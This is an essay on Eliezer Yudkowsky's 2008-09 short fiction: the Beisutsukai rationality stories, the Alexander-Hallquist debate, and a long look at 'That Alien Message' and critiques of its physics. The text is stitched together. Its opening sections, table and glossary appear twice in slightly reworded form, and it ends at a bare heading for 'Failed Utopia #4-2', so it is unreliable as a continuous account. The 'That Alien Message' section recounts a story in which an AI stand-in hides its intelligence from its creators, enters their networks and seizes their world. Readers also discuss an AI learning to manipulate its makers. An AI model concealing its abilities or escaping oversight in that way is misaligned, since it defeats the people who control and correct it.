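# Yudkowsky's short fiction on Overcoming Bias: "That Alien Message", "Failed Utopia #4-2" and the Beisutsukai stories

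## Overcoming Bias and the Beisutsukai stories, 2008 to 2009

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that an AI far more capable than people would probably destroy them. In 2008 and 2009 he also published short stories, most of them on Overcoming Bias, a blog about how human reasoning goes wrong and what people might do about it. The blog started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers, according to the EA Forum's entry on Less Wrong. Yudkowsky founded Less Wrong in March 2009, with his old posts as its first content.

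A reader who claimed to be paying Yudkowsky to build safe AI asked why he was blogging at all. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on his essay *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, that the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he worked for, had trouble finding recruits and explaining itself. He planned to write out the basics in full and turn them into a book that teenagers would read, and the institute would hire some of those readers seven years later. The stories were part of the same effort, and most of them dramatize an idea that he also argued for in an adjacent essay.

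| Story | Date | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Initiation Ceremony* | 28 March 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *The Failures of Eld Science* | 12 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *That Alien Message* | 22 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Class Project* | 31 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *The Ritual* | 11 October 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Failed Utopia #4-2* | January 2009 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Final Words* | 27 April 2009 | Less Wrong |

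Three terms are useful for reading these stories. Bayesian updating means revising the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted what was observed. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an earlier tutorial by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and about 9.6% of those without it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. A bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. A positive mammogram is about eight times more likely with cancer than without, so it provides roughly three bits. An intuition pump is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuition, such as John Searle's story of a man who answers letters in Chinese by following a rulebook, without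 understanding any of them.

### The secret society and its entrance exam

Five of the stories concern the beisutsukai, a secret order in a world where scientific knowledge has gone underground. LessWrong Wiki's *Beisutsukai* derives the word, which means "Bayes-user", from *beisu*, a loose Japanese rendering of "Bayes", and *tsukai*, "user". The order's other name, the Bayesian Conspiracy, began as a joke in the tutorial, where a mock "fun fact" described a shadowy group of scientists who controlled publication, grants and tenure. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the joke in Coding Horror's *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, where he congratulated readers who could solve a Bayes puzzle unaided on being natural initiates. But according to LessWrong's entry on the idea, Yudkowsky proposed it "less than half in jest", on the theory that more people would learn Bayesian reasoning if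 it came with the trappings of a secret society.

He gave the reasoning in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, which appeared on the same day as the first story. Social psychologists find that people value what looks scarce, especially information. He argued that because anyone can learn science from a textbook, people assume it cannot matter much, and they join cults that keep their nonsense secret. If robed initiates instead kept physics in a vault and publicly demonstrated what it could do, people would be desperate to get in. Yudkowsky said he was not seriously proposing this ("at least, not at the moment"). He wanted readers to prize a scientific truth as if they had stolen it, and to distrust any robed organisation that would not show its data.

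A practising scientist among his commenters objected that research depends on strangers being free to check it, so a walled-off science would soon be a worse one. Another commenter pointed out that cult secrets are easy to learn once you are inside, whereas physics is hard even for insiders. Both objections seem right to me as objections to a policy, but secrecy in the stories also leaves students something to discover, and the objections don't undermine that purpose.

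## Overcoming Bias and the Beisutsukai stories, 2008 to 2009

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher, best known for arguing that an AI far more capable than people would probably destroy them. In 2008 and 2009 he published short stories, most of them on Overcoming Bias, a blog about how human reasoning goes wrong and what people might do about it. According to the EA Forum's entry on Less Wrong, the blog started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its primary authors. Yudkowsky founded the Less Wrong site in March 2009, with his old posts as its first content.

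A reader who claimed to be paying Yudkowsky to build safe AI asked why he was blogging at all. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on his essay *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, that the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he worked for, had trouble finding recruits and explaining itself. He planned to write out the basics in full and turn them into a book. Teenagers would read it, and the institute would hire them seven years later. The stories were part of the same effort. Most of them appeared alongside essays on the same idea, so readers met it as both an argument and a scene.

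| Story | Date | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Initiation Ceremony* | 28 March 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *The Failures of Eld Science* | 12 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *That Alien Message* | 22 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Class Project* | 31 May 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *The Ritual* | 11 October 2008 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Failed Utopia #4-2* | January 2009 | Overcoming Bias |
| *Final Words* | 27 April 2009 | Less Wrong |

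Three terms are helpful for reading these stories. Bayesian updating means revising the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted what was observed. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an earlier tutorial by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a group of women, 1% of whom have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of the women with cancer and about 9.6% of those without it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% probability of having cancer. A bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so the positive mammogram, which is about eight times likelier with cancer than without, provides roughly three bits. An intuition pump is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for a thought experiment meant to draw out a particular intuition, such as John Searle's story of a man who answers letters in Chinese by following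 a rulebook but understands none of them.

### The secret society and its entrance exam

Five of the stories concern the beisutsukai, a secret order in a world where scientific knowledge is now kept secret. The word means "Bayes-user", and LessWrong Wiki's *Beisutsukai* derives it from *beisu*, a loose Japanese rendering of "Bayes", and *tsukai*, "user". The order's other name, the Bayesian Conspiracy, began as a joke in the tutorial, in a mock "fun fact" about a shadowy group of scientists who controlled publication, grants and tenure. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the joke in Coding Horror's *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, congratulating readers who could solve a Bayes puzzle unaided on being natural initiates. But according to LessWrong's entry on the idea, Yudkowsky proposed it "less than half in jest", on the theory that the trappings of a secret society would help spread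 a deep understanding of Bayesian reasoning.

Yudkowsky gave the reasoning in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, which appeared on the same day as the first story. He argued that people value what looks scarce, especially information. Because anyone can learn science from a textbook, they assume it cannot matter much, and they join cults that keep their nonsense secret. If robed initiates kept physics in a vault and let outsiders see only what it could do, people would be desperate to get in. Yudkowsky said he was not seriously proposing this ("at least, not at the moment"). He wanted readers to prize a scientific truth as if they had stolen it, and to distrust any robed organisation that would not show its data.

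One of Yudkowsky's commenters, a practising scientist, objected that research depends on public peer review, so science done in secret would soon get worse. Another commenter pointed out that cult secrets are easy to learn once you join, whereas physics is hard even for insiders. These are good objections to secrecy as a real policy, but they don't address its other use in the fiction, which is to leave the students something to discover.

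*Initiation Ceremony* opens with a young man named Brennan following a hooded guide down 256 steps to a mirrored room full of robed figures. The guide recites the names of dead probability theorists, holds out a ring, then closes the hand on it and gives Brennan a problem. Women make up three-fourths of the room. A group called the Heresy of Virtue includes half of the men and three-fourths of the women. The guide asks for the probability that the guide is a man, given that the guide is a member.

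In a group of sixteen people, twelve are women, nine of them Virtuists, and four are men, two of them Virtuists. Two of the eleven Virtuists are therefore men, so the probability that a Virtuist is a man is 2/11, or about 18%. Odds give the same result. Before the guide mentions the heresy, the odds of man to woman are 1 to 3. Half the men and three-fourths of the women are Virtuists, a ratio of 2 to 3, and multiplying the two ratios gives 2 to 9. The news about the heresy lowers the probability of a man from 25% to 18%, which is a little over half a bit of evidence.

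Brennan immediately answers two-elevenths. Shocked laughter follows, and the guide tells him the answer is one-sixth. Someone tells him in a stage whisper to just say it. Instead he reworks the problem out loud, gets two-elevenths again, and adds that he doubts the premises anyway, because the numbers are too neat and the room holds an odd number of people. His doubt is justified, since the fractions give whole numbers of people only if the headcount is a multiple of sixteen. The hand opens and he gets the ring.

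The scene is about reporting what you calculated when everyone wants you to report something else. One reader thought Brennan had failed as a Bayesian, because he was more likely to be wrong than a whole room of experts. Other readers answered that he does take that possibility seriously, which is why he recalculates in public, where anyone could catch an error. Also, if the Conspiracy stages the same laughter for every candidate with the right answer, the laughter is no sign of a mistake and Brennan should not change his answer, though he can't be sure that it is staged. A different complaint came from a reader who had suffered a brain aneurysm and for a while could not do simple logic without pen and paper. The ceremony would have turned that reader away, and it isn't obvious that the lost ability was rationality rather than mental arithmetic.

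### Thirty years and one month

In *The Failures of Eld Science*, Brennan has joined a class of five under a master named Jeffreyssai. "Eld" science is the science of our era, and the lesson concerns something its physicists missed for over thirty years: "not Einstein, not Schrödinger, not even von Neumann". Jeffreyssai never names it, but Yudkowsky was in the middle of a long series on quantum mechanics and had posted an essay called *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* the day before.

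In the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett published in 1957, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a branch of the world that no longer interacts noticeably with the rest. Schrödinger's equation of 1926 describes a physical system as a spread of possibilities evolving together, and Everett applied it to everything, including instruments and physicists. Many textbooks add that a measurement "collapses" the spread to a single result, but in Everett's reading there is no collapse.

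The students attribute Eld scientists' failure to see the answer to grant proposals, teaching loads and too few people working on the problem. Brennan suggests that nobody needed the answer for anything, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists needed answers to build a bomb. Jeffreyssai's explanation is that Eld scientists thought it acceptable to take thirty years. He asks how long a major problem should take if nobody wastes time, and Brennan says a year. Jeffreyssai proposes a month and has a student do the calculation. Thirty days of sixteen waking hours make 28,800 minutes, which is enough for 5,760 insights at five minutes per original thought, more than any single problem needs.

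Jeffreyssai concedes that nobody really thinks at that rate. The calculation's greater weakness is that it counts only the insights on the successful path and leaves out the wrong turns, which take up most research time. Jeffreyssai also says in passing that it assumes the existing experimental evidence is enough to determine the answer, but a working physicist seldom knows whether it is.

Brennan ends with the story's most interesting idea, that Eld scientists used up the supply of deep confusions by publishing every solution, so nobody could practise resolving one. Physicists trained on settled knowledge, and when quantum theory arrived they were intelligent but inexperienced at resolving the kind of confusion it raised. A society that hides its results can give each new class of students the same great problem to solve.

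In Yudkowsky's *Class Project* (2008), Jeffreyssai complains that Einstein took ten years over general relativity ("Too slow!"). Yudkowsky had taken this view of Einstein further in *That Alien Message* nine days before. Jeffreyssai gives his five students one month to find the correct theory of quantum gravity, which would join quantum mechanics to general relativity. They write down approaches separately before anyone may criticise. One wants to banish infinities from the mathematics, and another wants to remove time from the equations. Brennan can only think of an obvious question, which is why the energy in quantum mechanics is the same quantity as the energy that curves spacetime. After thirty-seven seconds of silence, somebody says "I have an idea…" and the story ends.

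The scene stops because Yudkowsky did not have the theory either. "I am not a physicist, but, hey, neither is Brennan," he wrote underneath. Readers who knew more physics told him that Brennan's puzzle was nothing new, since both theories already derive energy from the way a system changes under shifts in time. The scene is quite a good portrait of how to start on a hard problem, but it is no evidence of how long the problem should take, and real physicists have not yet solved it. Nautilus' *What Physicists Have Been Missing* lists reconciling gravity with quantum physics among the questions the field has worked on for a century.

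### A white room and a mountain

The last two stories cast more doubt on the school's powers. In *The Ritual*, a visitor from another conspiracy, an expert in an unnamed subject, tells the master, Jeffreyssai, that one of his long-held premises is probably false. Jeffreyssai sends word that his students must improvise the next day's classes without him, and spends the rest of the day keeping himself from repeating old thoughts. Then he goes down to a bare white room to decide. Tally marks on the wall show that he changed his mind on two earlier visits and kept it on five. No rule sets the right ratio, but if he had never changed his mind there, either the room would be useless or he would have been born knowing everything. The story ends as he asks himself the question.

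Yudkowsky had described the technique in the preceding essay, *Crisis of Faith*. Its main warning is against rehearsing the standard arguments on either side. A believer who does this is only retrieving stored thoughts, and that is how people stay in the religion they started with. The tally is a decent check on whether someone can change their mind at all, but Jeffreyssai cannot learn from it whether the two changes were improvements.

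In *Final Words* (Yudkowsky, 2009), Jeffreyssai dismisses the class on a mountaintop. The students expect to hear the real secrets, but he tells them there are none to give: "I cannot create masters. I have never known how to create masters." He says a student becomes a master, if at all, by using the art as far as it goes, seeing it fail in a real disaster, and rebuilding it. Brennan asks if that is the only way, and Jeffreyssai doesn't know.

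Jeffreyssai warns his students about the order's common faults. Its members look slightly harder for flaws in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, so each fallacy they learn to spot makes them stupider. They are too clever, and their enemies know it. Learning so much about their own biases also makes them underconfident, and they put off decisions that cannot wait. On the road afterwards, Brennan recalls a proverb saying it is futile to ask how a beisutsukai master knows a thing. He decides the proverb is stupid and starts working out how Jeffreyssai knew.

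### Science or Bayes?

Yudkowsky's essay *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, posted the day after *The Failures of Eld Science*, presents the argument behind the lessons on Eld science without characters. Under the rules of science, a researcher may propose any testable theory for any reason, and the theory remains a candidate as long as it survives experiment. The rules set no deadline or order for testing theories. They also provide no way to choose between theories that predict the same results, as many-worlds and the textbook collapse do for every experiment anyone has managed to run.

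A Bayesian is not stuck at that point, because they start with prior probabilities. Yudkowsky uses a simplicity prior, which gives a higher starting probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Collapse is an extra law on top of Schrödinger's equation, so it starts out less probable than the equation alone, and no observation has made up the difference. On this view, physicists had what they needed to draw the conclusion by the late 1920s, but failed to because their profession never required it. He treats the decades they lost as a measure of how much faster a trained Bayesian could go.

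The reasoning is valid, and priors do have to come from somewhere, but it needs many-worlds to be plainly correct, which physicists still dispute. In many-worlds every result happens, so its defenders have to explain why experimenters see some results more often than others, in exactly the proportions that quantum theory gives. Yudkowsky himself had written about this gap on 1 May. Critics reply that any explanation must count as part of the theory's description, and then it is no longer clear which theory is shorter. Some eminent physicists share Yudkowsky's confidence. David Deutsch of Oxford has compared colleagues who reject many-worlds to a Galileo who refuses to believe that the Earth goes round the Sun.

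Even if Deutsch is right, one case is weak evidence for a general claim about speed, and Yudkowsky chose it already believing he knew the answer. To show that Bayesians reach the right answer sooner, one would want a record of their early judgments on questions that experiments later settled, including the judgments that were wrong. The stories can't provide that evidence, because Yudkowsky decides what the students find.

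### Hallquist's charge and Alexander's reply

Doubts about the training arose inside the community before the stories had finished. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor to Less Wrong, posted *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* on 9 April 2009, eighteen days before *Final Words*. By "extreme rationality" Alexander meant the techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He granted that this ordinary good sense brings massive benefits but doubted that the extra techniques add much. He guessed that their correlation with success was about 0.1, which would account for 1% of the variation between people, and said that good use of rationality would look more like a three percent gain in productivity than like Napoleon conquering Europe. He was also sceptical that the technique in *Crisis of Faith* would change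 everything. Nobody had better numbers than his guesses, which are far more modest than the stories' idea of solving quantum gravity in a month.

In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist, who has also written as Chris Hallquist, attacked more sharply, calling Less Wrong "against scientific rationality". Alexander quotes Hallquist at length in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Hallquist wrote that perhaps an ideal reasoner would not need the rules of science, but people are not ideal reasoners, and dropping the rules on that ground is like abolishing the police because Superman wouldn't need them. Hallquist argued that science is largely a system of social institutions, and that this may be the only way ordinary people make progress on really hard questions. Hallquist also found Jeffreyssai's complaint about the thirty years strange, since either you have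 a way to go faster or you don't. To Hallquist, Yudkowsky's case that physicists were slow seemed to depend mostly on readers already agreeing with him about quantum mechanics.

Alexander conceded that he found Yudkowsky overconfident "a lot of the time", and he declined to judge the physics. But he showed that one of Hallquist's accusations was false. Hallquist had written that Yudkowsky never sent readers to other views of quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky had warned readers at the start of the series that such views existed, and had told them elsewhere to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trusted.

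Alexander answered the main charge by saying that nobody was wishing difficulty away. He said that thinking clearly may be a skill like rocket science, but no graduate school teaches it, and people assume that experts pick it up along the way. Hallquist had said that a cancer researcher gets more from cell biology than from probability theory. Alexander wanted researchers to know both, and pointed to people with doctorates who could analyse a metabolic cycle expertly and then use it to argue that vaccines cause autism. His work as a psychiatrist gave him a personal reason too. He would ask two of the best psychiatrists in his state the same question and get opposite answers, while his patient could not wait fifty years for the right one.

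Alexander's best example replaces many-worlds with a case where most readers already agree with the Bayesian. A well-conducted meta-analysis found evidence for psychic powers, with a probability below 1.2 in ten billion that chance alone would produce such results. By the usual standards of science, that is a triumph. Hardly anyone believes it, because psychic powers were so improbable to begin with, and a tiny chance of a fluke doesn't rule out a hidden flaw in the experiments. So scientists do use priors, whatever the official rules require, and Alexander would like them to do it well.

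That defends the Bayesian half of the stories but does not answer Hallquist's criticism of the other half. In the psychic case, a prior stopped people from accepting a bad result, but the claim about speed needs an example of someone reaching a good theory decades early. Alexander hardly claims otherwise. He speaks of "tiny preliminary seeds" of an art, and says he would still believe that such an art should exist even if Yudkowsky confessed to knowing nothing about it. In a later post, *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, he conceded that some of the usual criticisms of rationalists were fair when applied to the early days of Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong.

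His own idea of the training later moved well away from mnemonics and timed drills. In *The Craft And The Codex* (2018), he describes working through one disputed question after another, hoping to learn which rules of thumb to trust in which situations. He adds that he could write some of those rules down, but they would be much worse than the intuitions they came from. Jeffreyssai had similarly told his students on the mountain that what he said was not what they heard.

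## "That Alien Message", May 2008: how much can be learned from little data

*That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on today's scale. Potential Einsteins are one in a thousand there instead of one in a million, so a population of seven billion would include seven million. One night some stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars lie all over the galaxy, but the changes are timed so that the light reaches Earth at even intervals.

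Astronomers record the sequence as binary digits, bright or dim, and the first 96 show too much repetition for a compressed code. The digits come in groups of 32. The first two groups differ in only 7 places, whereas two random groups would differ in about 16, and a match that close would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. After nearly five hours, at digit 16,385, the message begins to repeat approximately, as a picture with 512 groups per row would. People guess that each group codes the colour of one dot, in four channels of 8 bits. But neighbours along a row are more alike than neighbours in a column, which would be surprising in an ordinary flat picture. The stars stop after 256 rows. The full grid has 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and takes about a month and a half to arrive.

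After years of analysis, researchers have two main theories. The first is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The second is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To guard against fitting their theories to data they have already seen, researchers sometimes show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

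A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the 3+2-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The third grid provides information about acceleration, since it takes at least three positions to show a change of speed. Physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the grids look almost exactly as expected.

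Millennia later, people notice that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, who are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation on the creatures' computer and that its creators are not very bright. The humans stand for an AI, and the aliens for its programmers. In the story, humanity's own AI projects always fail because the hardware melts, which Yudkowsky says he needed so that there would still be people around. Humanity hides its intelligence, gains access to the aliens' networks and takes control of their world before the aliens suspect anything. Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video in 2024.

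### Speed, numbers and use of data

Between the aliens' first attempt at communication and the takeover, half a billion years pass for humanity and three days for the aliens, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. The ten years between frames last about five milliseconds for the aliens, so to them the message is a video at roughly 200 frames a second. Humanity waits a million years for the aliens to explain how to signal back, which is less than nine minutes in the aliens' time.

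Yudkowsky's stated moral is that "even Einstein did not come within a million light-years" of using data efficiently. But his humans are also very fast and very numerous. Seven million Einsteins working for ten years would put 70 million Einstein-years of thought into each half-megabyte frame. Speed alone would let a physicist reach the usual conclusions sooner, and numbers let a civilisation try many theories at once. Both can make up for a shortage of data, up to a point, because people with more time to think can find patterns they would otherwise have missed. A real AI would need computing power for all that thinking, and the story can't be used to estimate how much.

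Yudkowsky says people sometimes object that there is a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but says they wrongly imagine this limit to be on a familiar human scale.

### What one bit can do

The limit Yudkowsky gives is that one more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next digit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of *p*. A 1 then eliminates the others, which have probability 1 − *p*, while a 0 eliminates *p*. The expected loss is

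*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = ½, where it equals one half. A surprising digit can do much more. If *p* is 1% and a 1 appears, 99% of the probability goes at once, but this happens so rarely that the expected loss is only about 2%.

At the maximum rate, each binary digit eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses. Singling out a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2^-*k* takes about *k* digits, so a billion equally likely hypotheses need 30. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, gwern compared someone who eliminates half of the hypotheses each day with someone who eliminates a quarter. For a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 days and the second 73. (The figures gwern gave, 20 and 49, are right for a million.) The slower reasoner needs about 2.4 times as much data however many hypotheses there are, which isn't a huge handicap. For Yudkowsky's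 claim to hold, humans must eliminate far less than a quarter per digit.

Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on all the data. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of digits. The simplicity prior gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of 2^-*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. As the digits arrive, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match them. It predicts the next digit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print each possible digit.

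The lecture slides *Universal Learning* prove a bound on this method's errors. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the digit that actually came next. If some program generates the sequence, the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most (ln 2)/2 times the length of the shortest such program. For a 500-bit program, the total is at most 173.

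By the same reasoning, the method can guess wrong at most 500 times, even if the sequence never ends. The 500-bit program starts with a weight of 2^-500, so the method must give the true sequence at least that much probability. Whenever it guesses wrong, it has given the right digit a probability of ½ or less, so more than 500 wrong guesses would push the sequence's probability below 2^-500.

No real machine can carry out the method, because it has to run every possible program, including those that run forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can identify those. Yudkowsky adds that the method, taken literally, would also create every computable sentient being inside the computation, and he is glad that it is "only a formalism".

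Most data carry far less than one useful bit per digit. Some digits are redundant, meaning you could predict them from earlier ones. In the story, if 7 digits in 32 typically change between neighbouring groups, predicting each group from the one before would shorten the message by about a quarter. The computational physicist titotal, who published a long criticism of the story's physics in 2023, gives the more extreme example of a 400-megapixel photograph of a pitch-black room, taken with the lens cap on.

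Other digits are uncorrelated with the question you care about. One of the story's first readers doubted that an AI could learn human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of alien species could have made the same video. Another reader, Marcello, listed what the AI might learn from the video, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the number of colours its makers could see. The first reader agreed that such facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but thought they would still leave a wide range of psychologies and little idea of how to manipulate the people behind the camera. This objection seems right, since data can be relevant to a question and still fall well short of answering it.

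### General relativity from three frames

Partway through, Yudkowsky applies the moral to real physics. He says that a Bayesian superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task, could be considering general relativity by the third frame of watching a falling apple through a webcam, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He adds that it might guess relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. A LessWrong wiki summary, reposted in 2012 as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, gives a much weaker version, in which a huge team of scientists works out something like Galileo's constant acceleration from a frame or two.

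People easily confuse thinking of a theory with having evidence for it. Three frames of a falling apple provide no usable evidence for relativity over Newton's theory. Near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so the frames don't change the odds between them. If relativity takes 20 more bits to describe than Newton's theory, the simplicity prior makes it about a million times less probable, and that ratio is the same after the third frame.

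Newton's law has a similar problem. Gravity weakens with distance, but over that metre it changes by only about three parts in ten million, so a webcam could not distinguish it from a constant downward pull.

Yudkowsky's supporting argument is about invention. Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and Yudkowsky says human mathematicians would have invented calculus even if they had never seen a billiard ball accelerate. This makes it plausible that a superintelligence would think of relativity, but seeing the apple would contribute very little. A mind that explores mathematics that thoroughly might write down the equations before it sees any webcam images.

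### titotal's apples

titotal read the claim more strongly. On this reading, a superintelligence would rate Newtonian gravity as highly probable after three frames, and would give relativity decent odds after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Just writing down the equations would not count, because a monkey at a typewriter could do that. Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious, but titotal's version is the one that matters for what an AI could do with its knowledge.

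titotal agreed that the first few images would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near the edge, some vanish on one side and others appear on the opposite side. From this an AI might infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the motion is speeding up. After that the returns fall quickly, and the two-thousandth frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing.

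The next step, from a falling apple to a force between masses, is much harder. Two apples dropped side by side accelerate downwards together and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. titotal calculated the attraction for two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, but forgot to divide the force by the mass, and so gave an acceleration more than ten times too small. With *G* for the gravitational constant, the correct figure is

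*a* = *Gm*/*r*² = (6.67 × 10^-11 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-11 m/s².

In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres. In empty space, and treated as points, they would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days given in titotal's post. Even with this correction, ordinary webcam footage would not show the attraction. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the force between the two apples. To measure the attraction between objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

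Several other explanations fit the frames just as well. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. One reader replied that this is not so strange, because any intelligent observer would assume that the world continues outside the frame. The spaceship explanation also supports Yudkowsky's claim a little. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that a falling object looks the same in a room on Earth as in an accelerating room, so the ambiguity in the video could well lead a clever mind towards his theory, though it would still have no evidence that the theory was true.

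titotal then revealed that both of the pictures in the post were computer-generated, and that neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong. This is a good demonstration that pixels alone do not guarantee any particular physics, though it doesn't settle how much a real photograph might contain. Some readers hoped that an AI could recover the spectrum of the light and work from there. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour values at each point, through filters whose properties the AI doesn't know, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers.

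### Which theory is simpler?

If the frames can't separate Newton from Einstein, their relative simplicity is decisive. A commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal's post on LessWrong, argued that people call Newton's theory simpler mainly because of how they learn physics. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν.

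The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side the matter and energy in it. Readers need years of mathematics to understand the symbols, but the commenter pointed out that a superintelligence might find curved spaces as natural as people find flat ones. Counting the explanation of curved space against general relativity, without counting an explanation of flat space against Newton's theory, would bias the comparison towards Newton.

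titotal asked which theory would take fewer lines of code to simulate a falling apple. The commenter replied that this confused the simplicity prior with a speed prior, which favours hypotheses that are quick to compute. A short equation can be terribly expensive to solve. Someone who believed in relativity could still use Newton's laws as a convenient approximation for an apple.

titotal partly conceded. Given everything Einstein knew, general relativity could be called the simpler theory, since it extends special relativity, which had come from the study of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. But an AI with three frames would have none of that background. The commenter agreed that relativity is much more natural to someone who already has reason to believe special relativity, and declined to defend the three-frame claim at all. By the end, the disagreement was mostly about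 the general point that humans are poor judges of which physical laws are simple, and there the commenter had the better argument.

Another commenter argued that apples and grass depend on organic chemistry, which Newton's mechanics cannot support, so a mind that had worked out which laws permit life might prefer modern physics as soon as it saw them. titotal replied that the two rendered pictures had needed no chemistry. The argument is stronger for a real photograph, but it supports quantum mechanics more than relativity, because chemistry hardly depends on gravity.

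### The cost of the camera

The laws of physics may also account for little of a hypothesis's complexity. In Solomonoff induction a hypothesis has to reproduce the actual pixels, so it also needs bridge rules, which specify how the physical world produces the observer's data. A commenter observed that for the apple, these rules would have to cover a camera, an Earth-sized planet and the presence of apples, which together are much more complicated than a law of gravity. The commenter guessed that an ideal reasoner of this kind would put most of its probability on hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's but simpler bridge rules.

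Someone else replied that a megabyte might be enough for the bridge rules, and that a gigabyte of video could plausibly be enough to learn the physics. Another reader cited Yudkowsky's estimate of only about 500 bits for the laws themselves.

These sizes matter because a hypothesis containing real physics is preferred only if it is shorter than a program that stores the pixels and prints them out. That program is roughly as long as the compressed frames. The physics hypothesis has to include the laws, the bridge rules and all the details they leave unexplained. Five hundred bits is negligible next to a half-megabyte frame like those in the story. A megabyte of bridge rules is a lot when three such frames total 1.5 megabytes before compression, and much of that is noise that any hypothesis would have to store. With hours of varied video, the same bridge rules would soon save more than the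 megabyte they take up.

Nobody in the thread had measured these quantities, so they are rough guesses. But they suggest that three frames are too few even for an ideal reasoner to settle on physics, let alone on Einstein's version of it. The bridge rules hardly affect the choice between Newton and Einstein, since both theories could use nearly the same ones.

### A mind with a world behind it

Readers had raised a more basic objection in 2008. The commenter Caledonian pointed out that the story's humans are good at analysing the message because they have spent their lives in a far richer world. Einstein's mind developed through constant experience, Caledonian wrote, but if you put him in a very fast computer with one frame to look at every decade, "he'll just go mad and die". Another reader similarly noted that the humans can guess at the laws of the aliens' universe because they can modify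 the laws they know from their own.

Yudkowsky partly addresses this by saying that even minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would think of projection, because their mathematicians would invent it anyway. That may be true of mathematics, but the humans in the story also bring evolutionary biology, cryptography and centuries of experience in telling good theories from bad ones. An AI that had only ever seen an apple would have to acquire the equivalent from somewhere.

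One commenter accepted that the humans were drawing on thousands of years of science and replied that a real AI would be in much the same position. Even read-only access to the internet would give it all of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so it would not need to work everything out from a few frames. This is a good answer to the question of whether such an AI could be dangerous, but it gives up the original claim about learning from little data. An AI that has read the internet has had an enormous amount of data, including textbooks on general relativity.

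A reader named Pearson wanted someone to show a limited, computable version of the ideal method a bent blade of grass or three frames of a ball, and see whether it came up with anything like modern physics. Someone replied in the thread that this evidence would be very dangerous to obtain, because any AI able to pass the test would be lethal unless its builders had already made it safe. Pearson answered that the test did not require a full AI, only a demonstration of how powerful the limited versions were.

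## "Failed Utopia #4-2", January 2009: an AI that makes people happy against their will

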